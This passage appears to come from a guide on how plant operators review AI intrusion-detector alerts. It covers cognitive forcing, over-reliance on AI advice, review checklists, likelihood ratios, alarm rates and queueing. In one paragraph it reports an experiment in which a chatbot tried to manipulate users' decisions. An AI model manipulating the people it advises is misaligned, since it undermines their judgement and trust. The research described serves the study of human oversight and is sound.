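| Scheduled scan for security holes | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, allowed by a firewall rule | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
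| Windows checking its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on an unstable Wi-Fi link | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, quarantined | Real | 10 | 4 |

"False alarm" here includes benign triggers such as the scheduled scan. The Windows row needs caution because the paper calls that case a true alarm in a footnote, on the grounds that the machine should never have made such a check. The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because calling all six cases false alarms would have scored 67%. Four of the 24 verdicts on the two real attacks were "false alarm".

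The scan was the easiest case to explain because the SOC's asset database, a list of what each machine is for, identified the scanner. To explain the developers' traffic, analysts had to know about the firewall rule. Only one gave an acceptable reason, "developer test", and one reviewer thought even that was too vague. Analysts often complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database.

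Moosmann and colleagues single out three strong and three weak performers. The strong performers came from IT support, networks and software development, so a shared background does not explain their results. They cited several log fields, compared the alert with the asset database, and searched for related events. One weak performer finished in 18 minutes and felt highly confident, but had not looked at details such as addresses and domains. Another struggled with the interface, although the SOC uses it every day. Neither confidence nor experience guaranteed good reasons, and an analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons.

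This contrast is suggestive at most. In the paper's case-by-case results, two of the three strong performers gave valid reasons in only two of six cases, no more than several colleagues did. The strong performers' habits are sensible to teach, but the study does not show that those habits produced better reasons.

The study tests how well people reason about alerts, not how much they rely on AI, because fixed rules raised the alerts and the researchers barred the use of AI. None of the six cases involved process data such as a tank level. Operators would probably explain a strange tank level better than these analysts explained the Wi-Fi traffic, but would probably be worse than the analysts at explaining a malicious script.

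### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means making people pause and think before they settle on a quick judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where it takes the form of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that require an alternative hypothesis before a diagnosis.

In the best-known test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. On some screens its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. On others, participants had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

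When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given cognitive forcing and 49% for people with no AI. The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48% with forcing. The effect size (the difference divided by the spread in results, where 0.5 counts as medium) was 0.66 for the gain in correct answers and 0.36 for the fall in over-reliance. Over all questions, however, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it, which implies that forcing made them somewhat worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

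A harder test, published in November 2026, produced evidence against the method. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%. It was actually right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the physicians gave their own classification before seeing the AI's.

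Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's classification first. Because there were only two possible answers, those who answered first agreed with the AI in the other 48% of cases. Their unassisted answers did not become less accurate, but their confidence in those answers dropped, and it did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgement instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

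The trial is small, and more than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students. The last ten recordings also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so the AI's errors may not be the only cause of the result. Even so, the trial resembles a serious situation at a plant, where an intruder starts feeding false data to a detector that has worked well for months. An operator who has just written "not a sensor fault" may abandon that correct judgement when the AI's verdict differs.

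The physicians committed to an answer but not to a reason, so when the AI contradicted them, they had no written observation to weigh against its verdict. A stated reason might have held up better than an answer alone. Explanation-first working depends on this, but neither experiment tested it.

The closest evidence on requiring a written response comes from *AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. People with no protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, but the same warning with a compulsory written response had no detectable benefit. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Participants also wrote after seeing the AI's recommendation, not before. The result still undermines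 the assumption that more effort means better checking. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed against a biased AI.

### When the AI is right and the person is wrong

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found that people did better with ChatGPT when they were invited to answer alone first, which suggests that answering first didn't make them reject good advice. In the study, 130 people tried two brain teasers with tempting wrong answers. People without help scored 33%, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and those invited to answer alone first scored 67%. The gap between the two ChatGPT groups is about half a standard deviation, a medium effect. The people who answered first also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions, perhaps because trying the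 puzzle had shown them that it was hard.

ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct, so the results show that people made better use of correct answers, not that they would catch wrong ones. Giving a first answer was also optional, and an operator at 2 a.m. will probably skip an optional step.

Other studies suggest that people cling to their own judgement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When the AI contradicted them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with it less and found it less helpful. Bashkirova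 and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, report that psychologists trust an AI's recommendation more when it matches their own judgement. An operator who has written "it's the contractor" may therefore be slow to abandon that explanation.

Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI judge independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When the researchers recombined recorded decisions in this way, accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary AI advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, but it was more accurate overall because the AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time.

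That gain may not carry over to a plant, because an intrusion detector whose alerts are nearly all false is a very different source of advice. A small plant may also have nobody to break the tie at night. The method's basic precaution is still easy to adopt. An operator who phones a colleague for a second opinion can describe the readings and ask what the colleague makes of them before mentioning either verdict.

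### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

Another approach removes the AI's verdict. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. At the water plant, the operator could ask for the evidence for and against a stuck sensor, then do the same for a leak and for falsified data.

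Two tests had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report that people who received evidence in this form decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also under-relied on it slightly more than people who received a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no gain in accuracy. Everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer to decide, and many engaged with the evidence only superficially.

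*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2025) applied the idea to intrusion alerts. Its assistant suggests which data to look at and shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending one. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster with it. These gains are for the assistant as a whole, so they do not show how much withholding a verdict contributed.

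Evaluative AI still leaves the choice of evidence to the system. If an intruder has falsified the level reading, the false reading appears in the evidence for and against every hypothesis. Operators would do better to write their own reason before using such a display. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared two assistants for investment decisions, one that builds on the user's stated reasoning and one that recommends first. One participant said that the first assistant's suggestions needed only a "small check" because they followed from his own thinking. The recommending assistant was better at raising options that people had not considered. An operator who has thought only of the contractor may need to be shown other options.

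### The cost, and who benefits

Cognitive forcing takes effort, and participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing screens as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says that participants disliked the interventions, although the average difference in preference in the 2021 data was small and not statistically significant. An expert in the same article thinks that professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate the extra effort better than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems.

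Withholding part of the AI's explanation would be a gentler way to make people think, but it seems to work less well than giving all of it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people finding shortest paths and 210 correcting text. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but less than full ones did.

People also differ in how much they gain. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing screens less than the simple ones.

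The low group did benefit on the easier half of the task. With forcing, it picked out the right ingredient 26% of the time, up from 9%, almost the same gain as in the high group. If that pattern holds at a plant, a concrete question such as "which reading looks wrong?" should help more operators than a request for a full diagnosis. No plant operators took part in these experiments, so how they would react is a guess.

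### Experts who cannot say why

The SOC study also supports an objection to asking operators for a reason first. Its analysts were usually right but usually could not justify their answers, so they may have known more than they could write. Experienced people recognise patterns without reasoning through them. An operator who has worked beside a pump for twenty years, for example, may hear that something is wrong long before being able to say what. Some of the analysts likewise confirmed that an alert had simply felt normal. Moosmann and colleagues concede that some may have known the cause but phrased it badly for lack of practice. Requiring an explanation may also favour causes that are easy to name.

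Nobody can check, hand over or teach an unstated reason. One analyst correctly called the developers' traffic a false alarm and gave the reason "download Ubuntu", the name of an operating system. In that security operations centre, such downloads call for investigation because they can conceal malicious activity. The same reasoning could lead the analyst to dismiss a real attack, and only the written reason revealed this. At a shift change, a colleague can confirm "the contractor is in the pump house" with one phone call, but has no way to check "it seemed fine", and a trainee learns nothing from it.

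Software might pass on some expertise without anyone having to put it into words. The assistant from Singh and colleagues learns what analysts consult for each kind of alert and suggests the same data to others. The researchers trained it on simulated analysts, so we don't know whether it captures real expertise. Knowing which data an expert consulted also doesn't show how the expert interpreted them.

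Intuition is most reliable when people have learned from many similar cases, as operators have with pumps and valves but rarely with intruders. An operator's feeling that a pump sounds wrong is therefore better evidence than a feeling that an alert is harmless. It would be reasonable to let operators make a further check because of a worry they can't explain, but to require them to give a reason for dismissing an alert. This would lead to some unnecessary checks, and none of these studies has tested it.

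Operators can also decide first and think of a written reason afterwards. Hussein Keke and colleagues use a psychological model that distinguishes rationalisation, in which people think hard to defend their first answer, from setting that answer aside to consider others. Asking for a reason can produce either. The operator therefore needs to write a reason that another person could check and find false. Someone could check "The level stayed flat for ten minutes while more water came in than went out" against the plant's records, whereas "that sensor is unreliable" would fit almost any alert.

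## A short set of questions for checking an alert

An operator who has to judge an alert at 2 a.m. is unlikely to invent a method on the spot. A review routine supplies one in advance, as a short fixed set of questions to answer before accepting, dismissing or escalating the alert. This one has six:

1. What exactly did the detector observe?
2. What harmless cause would produce the same thing?
3. What else should be true if this were an attack?
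4. What does an independent check show?
5. What would change my mind?
6. What happens if I am wrong, either way?

Nobody has tested this routine as a whole. It combines practices from nuclear plants and intelligence analysis with official advice on AI in operational technology. The evidence for those practices is thin, and some of it is discouraging. The operator should write down answers to the first three questions before opening the AI's verdict.

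### Good and poor answers

Suppose the invented water plant gets the alert "unusual tank level" at 02:14. The screen shows a steady 1.9 metres with the pump running. The operator might answer well or badly:

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observed? | "Level flat at 1.9 m since 02:04, with more water coming in than going out." | "Attack on the tank." |
| Harmless cause? | "Stuck level sensor. It has stuck twice this year." | "Probably a glitch." |
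| If an attack? | "Someone may have changed the controller's settings tonight without a work order." | "Hackers would do more damage than this." |
| Independent check? | "At 02:24 the technician read 2.3 m on the float gauge at the tank." | "The trend page also shows 1.9 m." |
| Change my mind? | "If the sensor's own display also shows 1.9 m, the sensor is probably stuck." | "More information." |
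| If wrong? | "If I ignore an attack, the tank overflows at about 04:15. If I stop the pump for nothing, the town still has water." | "Better safe than sorry." |

The first question separates what happened from what it might mean. Detectors often make this needlessly hard. *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems* (Nunes, Kayan and colleagues, 2024) points out that most proposed systems for industrial networks emphasise detection and often reduce their output to "malicious" or "benign", which is not always informative for people outside security. The operator may therefore have to get the observation from the plant's own trend display. People usually go wrong by copying the alert's wording into the answer.

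Most alerts have a harmless cause, so operators can usually think of one easily, but they risk stopping at the first one that fits. If a sensor has stuck twice before, it is easy to blame it again, and an intruder who knows the plant might count on that. A good answer names a cause that someone could confirm and that accounts for everything in the answer to the first question.

To answer the third question, the operator has to predict something they have not yet checked. Many operators will not know what to predict because they have never seen an attack. A security colleague can help by writing a card that lists a few signs to look for with each type of alert, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine or the same oddity at another pumping station. Operators can also be wrongly reassured by the absence of a sign they had no way of seeing.

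An independent check uses evidence that an intruder or fault affecting the detector's data would not also have affected. The December 2025 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US agency CISA and seven other agencies recommends training OT teams to validate AI output with alternative sensors, such as human senses, vibration or temperature sensors, and voltage readings. A second sensor is independent only if its reading reaches the operator by another route. If two level sensors are wired to one controller, an intruder in that controller can falsify both readings. A common mistake is to check the alert by opening another screen. At the water plant, the operator could instead look at the float gauge, listen to the pump, or measure the motor's current at its cabinet.

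By the fifth question, the operator is leaning toward a decision. Naming a finding that would reverse it shows whether the decision is based on evidence, and often suggests one more easy check. The finding has to be something the operator could get on that shift, which rules out answers like "if the police called."

The last question covers both kinds of error because people tend to consider only the one they fear more. Nunes and colleagues note that taking an industrial network offline to stop an attack can have serious safety implications. Sometimes a step is acceptable whether or not the alert is real, and the operator can take it while still unsure. How probable an attack must be to justify a more disruptive step depends on the plant.

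### Self-checking in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have long taught their staff brief routines for catching errors, known in the industry as human performance tools. The US Department of Energy (DOE) describes them in its *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009). *Human Performance Improvement Tools and Situation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Outage* (Solberg and Kwei-Narh, 2023) explains twelve that workers use during maintenance shutdowns.

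The best known of these habits is self-checking, or STAR, for "stop, think, act, review". The worker pauses at the component, works out what should happen if the action is right and if it is wrong, acts, and compares the result with the expectation. In peer checking, two people do this together. A "questioning attitude" means looking for gaps and inconsistencies that challenge what everyone assumes about the job. The second, third and fifth questions borrow from these habits. The fourth can use another habit, three-way communication, in which the technician at the tank reads out "two point three metres", the operator repeats it, and the technician confirms it.

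These tools are mostly suited to preventing mistakes such as turning the wrong valve. Diagnosing an alert is a different task, and little is known about how well the tools work even for tasks like turning a valve. In *Human performance tools in nuclear power plant maintenance activities*, Oedewald, Skjerve and colleagues found little scientific literature behind the programmes and wrote that the concrete benefits "remain elusive". Paradies (2019), writing for a company that sells safety training, finds it strange that no research project has tested the tools as a set.

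There are measurements of how often people catch errors. For the US nuclear regulator, Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, drew on Korean records of licensed crews training in full-scale simulators. The records show how many errors the crews made, and how many of these the operator or a colleague noticed and corrected. Adding together the older control rooms and the fully digital ones gives:

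| Type of error | Errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 44 | 21 (48%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Planning and giving instructions | 229 | 63 (28%) |
| Carrying out actions | 97 | 19 (20%) |
| All | 379 | 105 (28%) |

The crews missed seven of the nine errors of interpretation, even with colleagues watching. Nine errors are too few for a reliable rate, but they matter here because operators have to interpret alerts. Park and colleagues also report on people who ran simplified simulators alone. On the more complex of the two simulators, students corrected none of their 82 errors and licensed operators corrected 3 of 27. The operators had not noticed those three errors at first, and corrected them only when the procedure called for the same task again or a related one.

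These studies counted errors and did not test STAR, so they cannot show whether training in it helps. But they suggest that a lone operator who has misread an alert will rarely notice the mistake by thinking about it again. A routine is more likely to catch the mistake if it has the operator check the plant again in a different way, as the fourth question does.

Solberg and Kwei-Narh also warn that a questioning attitude requires some understanding of the task. Without that understanding, it can lead to a lot of questions, some of them irrelevant and distracting. This is a reason to keep the routine short and to word it in terms of levels, flows and pumps.

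### Competing hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate way of comparing explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, which leads analysts to look only for evidence that supports their favourite theory. He describes the eight-step procedure in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* and calls it "surprisingly effective". The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ranks the one with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

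Ignoring the positive ratings can rank a poorly supported hypothesis above a well-supported one. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of a hypothesis with four items strongly in its favour and one strongly against, which scores −2. It loses to a hypothesis with almost nothing in its favour and one item mildly against, which scores −1.

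The method did not help in a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, told them the sizes of four invented tribes and how common 12 characteristics were in each, and asked which tribe a captured man belonged to. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the most probable tribe, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who answered. Mandel and colleagues found in the same experiment that the trained group was better at recognising which facts were useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate.

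Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones, and the method has no step for doing so. This omission would be serious for intrusion alerts, where the rarity of attacks greatly affects the answer. However, 15 trained analysts tested whether their conclusion would hold under different assumptions, compared with only one untrained analyst. People evidently seldom ask what would change their minds unless told to, though there was no sign in the trial that asking made them more accurate.

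The layout of the grid may matter too. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff the same kind of problem in three formats. People who saw each hypothesis in its own row were less likely to show confirmation bias. Heuer's layout, which puts hypotheses in columns, did not have this benefit. A form for alerts could therefore give "stuck sensor", "leak" and "false data" a row each, with the evidence alongside. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so the problem Heuer set out to solve may be smaller than he believed.

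The tribe problem was also tidier than the problems at a plant, since the analysts could assume that every fact was true. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier tests of the method generally used evidence of this kind. Dhami and colleagues argue in the 2019 paper that a method that fails on a simple problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. For alerts, it seems reasonable to keep Heuer's practice of naming several explanations, drop his scoring, and start from how often alerts are real.

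### One alert worked through

A likelihood ratio expresses how much a piece of evidence should change the operator's estimate. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Multiplying the odds of an attack by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

At the water plant's original settings, about one alert in 1,050 is real, so the operator starts with odds of roughly 1 to 1,050. The controller's log shows that someone changed the source of its level reading at 01:58, and there is no work order for the change. Suppose an unscheduled change like this accompanies 60% of real alerts and 3% of false ones. It is then 60 / 3 = 20 times as likely to accompany a real alert as a false one.

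Next, the technician reads 2.3 metres on the float gauge, while the screen still shows 1.9. Suppose a local gauge's reading differs from the screen in 80% of real alerts and 1.6% of false ones. A mismatch is then 50 times as likely when the alert is real.

| Evidence | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 1 to 1,050 | 0.1% |
| Unscheduled change (× 20) | 20 to 1,050 | 1.9% |
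| Gauge contradicts screen (× 50) | 1,000 to 1,050 | 49% |

Both ratios are invented, and plants are unlikely to have recorded enough attacks to measure their own. An operator wouldn't do this multiplication at night, but it is useful beforehand for deciding which checks belong in the routine. An unscheduled change sounds alarming but leaves the probability of an attack below 2%, whereas a walk to the tank brings it to about 50%.

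The AI's verdict has no row of its own because the starting odds already account for the alert. If the operator opens the verdict and finds "attack, 75%", that percentage comes largely from the data that raised the alert, so multiplying by it would count the same evidence twice.

A 49% probability of an attack leaves 51% for harmless causes, chiefly a stuck sensor. A stuck sensor would explain the disagreement with the gauge as well as an attack would, so a ratio of 50 is probably too high for an alert about a flat level. The answer to the fifth question gives a way to check whether the sensor is stuck. The technician looks at the small display on the sensor itself, which shows 2.3 metres. The sensor is working, so the number must be changing somewhere between the sensor and the screen.

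The operator doesn't need to settle whether an intruder or a faulty connection is changing the level reading, because in either case the controller is acting on a false level and will not stop the pump at 4 metres. The operator stops the pump at its local switch, as the plant's procedures allow. The tank is still above the 2 metres at which the pump normally starts, so the town's water supply is unaffected for now. The operator leaves the network connected, asks the technician to keep reading the float gauge, and escalates the alert as a suspected intrusion.

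### When two checks are really one

Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the two checks are independent, both when there is an attack and when there isn't. Suppose that instead of sending someone to the tank, the operator reads the "tank gauge" on a control room panel, which takes its data from the same server as the controller's log. Corrupted data on that server could produce both a logged change that nobody made and a level that contradicts the main screen.

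The panel then adds no evidence beyond the log. Given what the log already shows, the contradiction is about as likely without an attack as with one, so its ratio is 1 instead of 50. The odds stay at 20 to 1,050, and the probability of an attack falls from 49% to 1.9%. If the corrupted server is just as likely to show a false log entry without an attack as with one, the first ratio is also 1, and the probability returns to one in 1,050.

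This low figure should not reassure anyone, because it means the operator learned nothing from either check. An intruder who controlled the server could also make the log look clean and the panel agree with the screen. An operator who took those as two separate all-clears would dismiss a real attack because of evidence the intruder had faked.

The results of two checks can also share a harmless cause even when the checks use different data. A technician might have replaced the level sensor that evening, entered the wrong scale, and forgotten to record the job. The operator would then find both an unscheduled change and a gauge that contradicts the screen. If one in ten harmless alerts with an unscheduled change also had a contradictory gauge, the second ratio would be 80 / 10 = 8. The odds would be 160 to 1,050, a probability of about 13%. Dhami and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that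 Heuer's grid discourages analysts from noticing such connections because it has them consider the evidence one item at a time. An alert form can counter this by including a question about where each reading came from.

### An alert that ends as a benign trigger

At 10:40 on a weekday, the detector reports a new device writing to a pump controller. The operator records that an unfamiliar laptop sent three commands to pump 2's controller between 10:31 and 10:36. The obvious harmless cause is a contractor who is due to update that controller. If this were an attack, the operator would expect commands to other controllers, or changes to settings unrelated to the update.

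An intruder could be using the contractor's laptop even while the contractor is on site. The operator phones the number on the signed work order and asks for the laptop's network address and the three new settings. The contractor gives the address and reads the settings from the controller's front panel, and all of them match the alert and the work order. The operator decides to treat any command that arrives after the contractor unplugs the laptop as a reason to suspect an intruder again. Pump 2 is on standby, so waiting would do little harm. The contractor unplugs the laptop at 11:15, no more commands arrive, and the operator closes the alert as a benign trigger.

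The record should state that the detector's observation was correct, so that nobody later retunes it to ignore laptops. However, the check would not reveal malicious code that an infected laptop had added to the controller along with the approved settings. To find that, an engineer would have to compare the controller's program with a trusted copy.

### How the routine turns into box-ticking

Most alerts end like the contractor's. After a few hundred of them, an operator knows which answers will close the form and can write them without checking anything. The routine also adds to the workload it is supposed to manage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that false alarms from AI increase operators' mental load and distract them, which can lead to more errors.

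The trial with British analysts shows how a completed form can conceal this. All 25 trained analysts drew and filled in the grid, so a supervisor who only counted completed grids would have passed them all. But only 16 reached a conclusion that matched their own grid, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. Among the untrained analysts, the conclusion matched the working in all 16 cases that the researchers could check.

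At a plant, there would be fairly concrete signs that operators were filling in answers without doing the checks. The same sentence appears under "harmless cause" for different kinds of alert. The entry for the independent check has no reading, time or place. Someone records a gauge reading two minutes after the alert, although the walk to the tank takes six. The recorded gauge readings always match the screen to the last decimal, or the conclusion contradicts the answers above it. A supervisor can look for these signs by comparing a handful of closed alerts with work orders and door records.

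This is partly due to the form. If it won't close until every box is filled, operators will write something in each one. They should be able to write "not checked, nobody available to go to the tank" without getting into trouble, because the next shift can act on that, whereas an invented gauge reading would mislead them.

Managers also cannot assume that people will use a method they have learned. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 report that army intelligence officers resisted Heuer's method despite training and repeated instructions. They also describe an experiment with 191 law students in which only about a third of those trained in the method reported using its grid.

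### When to stop and escalate

The "stop when unsure" rule requires nuclear workers to halt the job, notify a supervisor and get help from someone who knows more. Solberg and Kwei-Narh observe that people need a fair understanding of a task to recognise that they don't know enough to do it. An operator judging an intrusion alert may lack that understanding, so the plant should write down when to escalate instead of relying on the operator to feel doubt.

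It seems sensible for the operator to escalate if an independent check contradicts the screen, if no harmless cause accounts for everything observed, if the alert concerns equipment that protects people, or if nobody can make an independent check and a wrong reading could cause harm. No study has tested this list. In the last situation, searching the screens further would not help, because all of them may depend on the same data.

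The operator keeps running the plant after escalating an alert. The agencies' guidance recommends training staff to respond when AI output proves invalid, and writing procedures that set out each person's role. For the water tank, the procedure might specify who reads the float gauge, how often, and at what levels to start and stop the pump by hand. The person who takes over the alert should get the readings and their sources before hearing the operator's suspicion.

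## How long a review may take

The operator at the fictional water plant waited ten minutes for one gauge reading before deciding anything. Whether that was too long depends on how soon an attack could cause harm and how many other alerts needed review.

### How fast harm can develop

Process safety time is the time between a failure in a process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if nothing prevents it. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* takes this definition from IEC 61508-2, an international safety standard. (EEMUA is an association of companies that use industrial equipment.) In the tank example, the false level reading began at 02:04 and the tank would overflow at about 04:15, so the process safety time is about 130 minutes.

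The operator had less than that, because the alert did not appear until 02:14. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time left after an alarm:

time left = (value at which harm occurs − value at the alarm) / rate of change.

Suppose the tank overflows at 4.5 metres. At 02:14 the actual water level was 2.1 metres and rising by 2 centimetres a minute, so the tank would overflow in 2.4 / 0.02 = 120 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow also call this shorter period the process safety time. A member of the committee for a related standard, IEC 61511, complained in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that people often misuse the term, and that even the official definition only partly helps in setting response times for equipment. Anyone given a figure for process safety time should therefore ask what moment it is measured from.

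The calculation should also assume the worst an intruder could do. An intruder could close the valve to the town as well, which would keep all the incoming water in the tank. If the level then rose by 4 centimetres a minute, the time left would fall to 60 minutes. If someone needs 15 minutes to reach the pump and stop it, and the plant wants another 15 as a margin, the operator has 30 minutes to decide, until 02:44.

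Many processes are faster than a water tank. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three failures in a chemical plant's distillation unit, including an overheating compressor and a column under too much pressure. In all three, the equipment reached its design limit in well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's 2007 guidance recommended as the minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. The operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act within that time. Where the process is too fast for this, the plant needs automatic protection, because a shorter list of questions will not help.

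The time for a review can also run out before anyone gets an alert. At the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, a tank's level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm never sounded. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed, which led to an explosion.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Control rooms have long had guidance on the number of ordinary process alarms one person can manage. The main documents are ISA-18.2, a US standard, IEC 62682, its international counterpart, and EEMUA 191, an industry guide. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their figures together:

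| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The target is one alarm per ten minutes, on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, all three documents treat 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

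Some of these figures come from older editions. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 is still current, although ISA announced in 2022 that it was starting a revision. The second edition of IEC 62682 came out in 2022. The Safety Centre used the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191, but a fourth edition replaced it in November 2024. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the new edition adds material on remote sites, so a utility with unstaffed pumping stations should take its targets from that edition.

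The Safety Centre's benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms, and the Centre advises smaller plants to adjust them. The guidance also concerns alarms that call for a definite action, such as closing a valve. An AI intrusion alert usually needs more diagnosis, and it adds to the process alarms. An operator who already gets 12 alarms an hour has no spare time to review an intrusion alert, even if the detector raises only one a day.

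Alarm rates on some ships are far higher than these. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* describes cruise ships with up to 2,600 alarms a day and a peak of 4,691 in ten minutes. Crews responded by silencing alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassing the alarm circuits. On one ship, a pilot project cut the number of alarms by almost half in six months without new technology.

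### The queue for one reviewer

Well before reviews fill the whole hour, alerts start to wait. Suppose 12 alerts an hour arrive at random and one person reviews them in order. Reviews take 4 minutes on average, though some are much longer than others. They fill 48 minutes of each hour, a load of 80%. The standard formula for such a queue, which assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, is

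average wait = load × average review time / (1 − load).

This gives 0.8 × 4 / 0.2 = 16 minutes before anyone looks at an alert. Another 30 seconds per review more than doubles the wait:

| Average review | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 4.5 minutes | 90% | About 40 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100% | Grows without limit |

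The wait grows so quickly because a reviewer can't use quiet minutes to review alerts that haven't arrived yet. When several alerts arrive together, the reviewer can clear the backlog only in spare time, which at 90% load is six minutes an hour. The analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues had five minutes per case, which would leave no spare time at this arrival rate.

The formula gives long-run averages. A reviewer who starts a shift with no backlog will see shorter waits at 90% load, because the queue at that load takes many hours to build up. If every review took the same time, the waits would halve. But false alerts come in clumps, which makes waits longer, and fatigue also lengthens them if it slows the reviewer down. The operator also has to run the plant, and someone who can spare only 30 minutes an hour for alerts can't keep up with 48 minutes of reviews an hour.

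The detector at the water plant raises about ten false alerts a day. If the full six-question routine takes ten minutes, those alerts occupy the operator for 7% of the day, and an alert waits less than a minute on average. At that rate, the physical process limits how long a review may take, rather than the queue of alerts. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, there would be 100 alerts a day, which would occupy the operator for 69% of the day, and the average wait would be 23 minutes. That is most of the 30 minutes the operator has to decide about the tank.

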